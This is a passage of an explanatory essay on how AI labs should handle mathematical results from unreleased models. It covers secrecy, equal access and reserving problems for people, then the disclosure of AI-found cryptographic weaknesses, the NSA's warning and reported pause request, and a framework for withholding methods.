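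Grading also takes a lot of expert time. The experts spent a total of 60 working days on at most 50 answers. At that rate, 4,000 answers would take one person about 19 years. Lean could do much of the checking, but it could not grade exposition and citations.

A lab could also test a model, without internet access, on theorems published after its training data ends. These would include very hard problems, and the lab could compare the model's proofs with human ones. It would have to make sure that no early draft or talk was in the training data. The lab could learn most of what it needs to know before release this way. But these tests couldn't show that a model can go beyond what people have done, so a lab might still want to try a few open problems.

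### Why silence would be worse

If a lab solves open problems with an internal model, it could withhold the results until others can use the model. Readers could then question the model about its proofs as soon as they are published, and the lab couldn't use the theorems to advertise a model that nobody can buy yet.

But people would be working on solved problems without knowing it. Under this rule, the October results would still have been secret on 5 December. If one person had been working full-time on each of the roughly 234 problems that OpenAI counts as fully solved, together they would have spent 39 working years on them during those two months.

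Not all of that time would have been wasted. Gowers learned a lot from failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and people who don't know the answer may find a better proof. But researchers who know that a solution exists can still choose to look for their own, and a lab that keeps the solution secret takes that choice away from them. Secrets also leak, and the dispute over credit for Navier–Stokes shows how much trouble a rumour can cause.

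Making labs wait to announce theorems until others can use the model also creates a safety problem, because it gives staff an extra reason to release a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready. The advisory group avoids this by asking labs to publish significant results as soon as possible.

### Would equal access end the complaint?

The Mathathon is some evidence that wider access to the models wouldn't resolve the objections. Its organisers were offering outsiders frontier models and free credits to run them, and 771 people signed a letter against it. Some of their objections were about unequal resources. They wrote that there is no reasonable future in which every research mathematician receives $20,000 in AI credits. (Each team would get that much if a hundred teams shared $2 million.) But most of the letter was about haste, corporate influence and the work left for others, and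 those problems would remain even if everyone had the credits.

The medallists' complaint would also remain. Sanderson reports many mathematicians saying that proofs no longer show that somebody has understood something. If they are right, giving everyone the same proof-writing model speeds up that change. Thousands of mathematicians with the Navier–Stokes model could use up the supply of thesis problems much faster than OpenAI did.

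Equal access to a model also doesn't give people equal computing power. In First Proof's October test, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra but cost $1,888, more than 50 times Astra's $36. The organisers worry that computing could become a barrier to basic research. Universities can't yet rely on models they run themselves, because the only system in the test with downloadable weights, built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 and solved none of the problems.

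Some people will have better access than others even if every mathematician has an account. Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to some models, typically a few days before release, and free use of its Pro models afterwards, though it has never paid him. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) gives the example of Alpöge, who tweeted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, in July. He had used Claude Fable 5, and as an Anthropic employee he also had access to the company's most advanced models and tools.

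So access to the model would mostly remove the unfairness. That matters a lot to a researcher who could have used the model to solve her own problem. Access would also let readers question the model about its proofs. It would do much less for someone who wanted to solve the problem without a machine.

### What each alternative would cost

| What a lab could do | Who bears the main cost | What it costs them |
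| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop testing on open problems until the model is public | The lab, and people who want the theorems | Less knowledge of what the model can do; results arrive weeks or months later |
| Test, but publish only when the model is open | Mathematicians working on the same problems | Time spent on questions that the lab has already answered |
| Give mathematicians access first | The lab, and mathematicians it doesn't choose | Computing and security work; a late start for those left out |
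| Reserve some problems for people | Anyone who wants the answers | A wait that could last years |

Reserving problems for students would protect them most directly, but it is the hardest option to arrange. Someone would have to choose the problems, and everyone with a ChatGPT subscription would have to leave those problems alone. Competitors could also learn what students are working on from a public list of thesis problems.

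In *Free Inquiry in Mathematics*, Thomas Sinclair (2026) of Purdue University rejects the idea that experts could decide who may work on what. He writes that expert knowledge can guide other people but "gives us no title to the territory". He defends anyone's freedom to play with a question for ten minutes or ask a machine about it, without permission from a company or from mathematicians. On that view, OpenAI was free to try the 4,000 problems. But people have less freedom to ask a machine when a company keeps the best one to itself.

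Giving mathematicians access first would address more of the two-tier complaint than the other options. A lab could let them use the model on their own problems for a few months before working through a long list of open problems itself. An outside body would have to choose the mathematicians, because a lab could use the choice to reward its friends. The main obstacle to early access is security.

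If a lab can't open the model safely, the advisory group's request becomes more reasonable the longer the model will stay internal. A lab that expects to release a model in five weeks does little harm by trying it on ten open problems first. A lab with no release date can learn most of what it needs from recent theorems and a small sample of open problems, and leave the other few thousand until mathematicians can use the model too.

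## When should a lab withhold the results themselves?

The advisory group's advice to publish significant results as soon as possible suits almost everything in the October release. But a new result in cryptography, the mathematics of the codes that keep data private, can show readers how to open other people's messages or forge their signatures. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses in cryptography. They published some findings and kept others secret.

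### How mathematics can weaken a code

Cryptography protects bank logins, private calls and city power grids, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Much of it depends on calculations that are quick to do but very slow to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. This kind of cryptography also needs a "trapdoor", a secret that lets the intended recipient do the slow calculation quickly.

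Nobody has proved that these calculations have to be slow. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that people have found only a handful of suitable mathematical problems, and that too few experts have studied them for anyone to be certain that no better attack exists. If somebody finds a fast method, the cryptography fails everywhere at once, even in software with no bugs.

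A partial advance can also be serious. Suppose an attacker has a thousand computers that each try a billion keys a second. Trying every 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. A mathematical shortcut that made the key only as strong as a 64-bit one would cut that time to about seven months.

### Tell the people affected, then publish

When security researchers find a critical flaw in a program, they usually tell its developers first and give them time to fix it before publishing. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) calls this responsible disclosure, though many researchers now prefer the term coordinated disclosure. Developers often get about 90 days. Without a deadline, they could leave the flaw in place indefinitely, and customers would not know they were at risk.

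A mathematical weakness is harder to handle this way. A software company can send its customers an update, but thousands of organisations may have built the same code into their products, and replacing it everywhere can take years. Replacing it also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

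### What the labs published

On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two attacks that its researchers had developed with Claude Mythos Preview. One targeted a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and did not threaten the full version. The other targeted HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages so that recipients can check who sent them.

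HAWK, a candidate for a future standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. This took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

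Anthropic followed the usual custom by telling HAWK's authors about the attack in June, giving advance copies to government and industry partners, and alerting NIST's public mailing list when it published. It could safely release the whole attack, with demonstration code, because no product depended on HAWK. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects, and said that universities, governments and companies would all need to help answer that.

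Four days later, OpenAI published its ten August proofs. One of them concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattices matter for post-quantum cryptography, the new codes meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break many current codes if somebody built a large enough one. OpenAI proved that even roughly finding the grid point nearest to a given target is hard in the worst case. It had no security reason to withhold this result, which isn't an attack and implies that one general shortcut for attackers probably doesn't exist. The result doesn't prove that lattice codes are safe, because they rely on randomly chosen problems, which may be easier than the worst ones.

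Anthropic's next lattice result was an attack. The company showed it to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of outside cryptographers, on 16 November and published it on 30 November. CIRG released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The group found that using the attack on NIST's current lattice standards would take a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which already no one could come close to carrying out. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

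CIRG expected somebody to improve the attack soon. This was a reason to publish it, because cryptographers needed to find out whether an improved attack would threaten these standards, and organisations were about to move their data to them.

### The warning and the reported request for a pause

The labs had other findings that they did not publish. On 2 December, the NSA, which both breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, told operators of classified systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some codes in current use, but it didn't say which ones. In a statement the same day, the NSA and two other US offices said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI,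 backed the call to move faster.

The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency wanted a small team at the labs to do any further work in close coordination with it. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

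Later reports differed on whether the government had requested or ordered a halt to this research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that the administration had asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied. He reported that in private talks going back to the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had described much faster progress than expected. The labs had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cited a Reuters report that the NSA had already imposed a shutdown and had proposed rules for future work.

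By 8 December, the NSA was disputing the reports and saying it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The agency could be right about that and still have asked for a narrower pause, since pausing one kind of research would hardly slow AI as a whole. It probably did ask for something, because several news organisations reported some version of the request, but nobody outside the talks can tell how binding it was.

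### The joint statement of 5 December

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). According to the labs, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The labs also said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

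The labs restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to commercial and internal models so that these won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used codes.

They announced no pause and defended testing models on cryptography before release, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. But they didn't say whether any of this research had stopped in the preceding weeks, so the statement doesn't settle the disagreement over the NSA's request.

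### Would a pause make people safer?

Officials have not publicly made the case for a pause, but VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption itself. This is a serious concern because the labs are largely responsible for their own security. A pause would keep them from developing methods that could be stolen.

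Other reasons for the request are easy to infer. Organisations need time to replace their codes, and even a few months without new attacks would help. Restricting the work to a small team would leave fewer people who could leak it. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it may want to learn of new methods first, though there is no public evidence that this motivated the request.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks labs, security agencies and cryptographers should coordinate when a discovery threatens codes that people use, and should allow time to assess the problem and protect users. She argues that this calls for caution about what to publish but doesn't justify slowing down discovery (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust a code because many experts have tried to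 break it and failed, and no one can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs.

Goldwasser's argument against a pause is strong, even though she co-founded a company that sells encryption products and the labs that cite her in their statement would rather keep working. A pause binds only the labs that agree to it, and it would stop them from testing the new standards just as everyone else is moving to them. If those standards have a serious flaw, it would be better to find it before the move is complete.

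She is less persuasive on timing. Slowing research at American labs may not prevent a rival from finding the same attack, but it could delay the rival, especially one that was planning to steal the attack from them. The two labs expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. A pause would be very valuable if it delayed an attack until after most of the world had moved its systems too. If rivals were only a month or two behind, a pause would mostly hold back the defenders. Nobody has published a good estimate of how far behind rivals are.

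A lab could also continue research on the new standards while pausing work on practical attacks against the old ones. People already know they need to replace the old standards, so defenders would learn relatively little from a better attack. This approach would preserve much of what Goldwasser wants and leave less for thieves to steal.

### A test for withholding a result

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) gives a framework for judging whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether others would make the same discovery anyway. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, but the paper warns AI researchers not to assume the same is true in their field. In the Axios article, the defence analyst Paul Scharre makes a case for suppressing a harmful finding that is difficult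 to discover but easy to reproduce.

A lab should also ask who could misuse the result, and who outside the company can judge. The table applies these questions to one ordinary theorem and two cryptographic findings.

| Question | The October zeta-function theorem | The HAWK attack | The undisclosed weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could misuse it? | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | Nobody at the time, since no product used HAWK | Possibly a government or criminal group with enough computing |
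| How soon would others find it? | Irrelevant to safety | Perhaps soon, since it took 60 hours and existing techniques | Perhaps within months, since two labs found weaknesses separately |
| Is there a repair? | None needed | Use another method or longer keys | Yes, but replacing the old codes takes years for many organisations |
| Who outside the lab can judge? | Any number theorist, with a Lean check | HAWK's authors and the experts who follow NIST's process | Government agencies and a few companies |
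| What should the lab do? | Publish at once | Tell the authors, then publish everything | Warn the public, but withhold the method for a limited time |

The zeta-function theorem is less dangerous than it may sound. It concerns prime numbers, which many codes use, but knowing more about how primes are spaced doesn't give anyone a fast way to recover two of them from their product. Attackers also don't need a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to run a program that works whenever the hypothesis is true. A lab should therefore worry most about results that contain a new method of calculation, and much less about proofs of things people already assumed were true.

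How soon others would find a result is the hardest thing for a lab to estimate. In the past, secrecy could last a long time. The NSA probably knew about one important code-breaking technique for years before university researchers published it. But Matthew Green points out that the HAWK attack used tools experts already had, only more thoroughly, and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Anyone with a similar model and $100,000 might be able to attack another code the same way. In such cases, the lab gains little time by keeping the result secret, and should use that time to warn people.

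The undisclosed weaknesses meet the test for withholding a method, provided the labs have described them accurately. They would not have justified total silence, because organisations won't replace their codes faster without a reason. A warning helps attackers a little, because they now know there is something to find. That may be why the labs are keeping even their discovery dates private.

### What secrecy costs

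When a lab withholds a method, very few people can check whether it works. Matthew Green warns that models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real. Mythos Preview found its AES attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If the December findings contain a mistake, organisations may be rushing to adopt the new codes for the wrong reason, though they will eventually need them because of quantum computers. If the findings are worse than the labs think, fewer experts can notice.

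For some attacks, a lab can provide evidence that the attack works without revealing the method. Cryptographers often publish challenge keys for others to break, as HAWK's designers did, and a lab could break one and publish the solution while keeping the attack secret. This wouldn't work for a weakness that nobody has yet turned into a working attack, which may well be the case here.

Vague warnings also cause confusion. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies still plunged, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. A US official told the public that "People don't need to hoard food." Soghoian argues that carrying out a major computer upgrade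 in a panic is expensive.

While the work is secret, the labs can't cite the mathematicians whose ideas the models used, and outsiders can't establish who found what first. A university cryptographer may be close to the same discovery without knowing that anyone has asked for it to stay private. If she publishes it, she exposes users to the attack, and she may lose credit for the discovery if the labs then reveal that they had it months earlier.

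Secrecy also lets a few companies and officials decide what everyone else may know. The labs have commercial interests, and the NSA benefits when foreign governments use codes it can break. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh the value of keeping a flaw secret against the danger of leaving people exposed, but Soghoian thinks the process is biased. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and allow them to talk, and he wants NIST to speak for it instead of the NSA. VandeHei compares the NSA's hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime, but is less concerned and calls the handling of the encryption findings "smart, proactive thinking".

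Anthropic gave CIRG, an outside group, two weeks with the lattice results. The labs could let a similar group examine the secret findings and say publicly whether withholding them is still justified. That would mean trusting a few more people with the method, but Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, says his company has already been briefed on the problem, so some people outside the labs and the government know about it.

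The labs could also set a date for reviewing the decision, as security researchers do with software flaws. The Yang–Mills committee wanted a short, fixed time limit even for a much less dangerous result. The joint statement gives no date for publishing the methods or for deciding whether to publish them.
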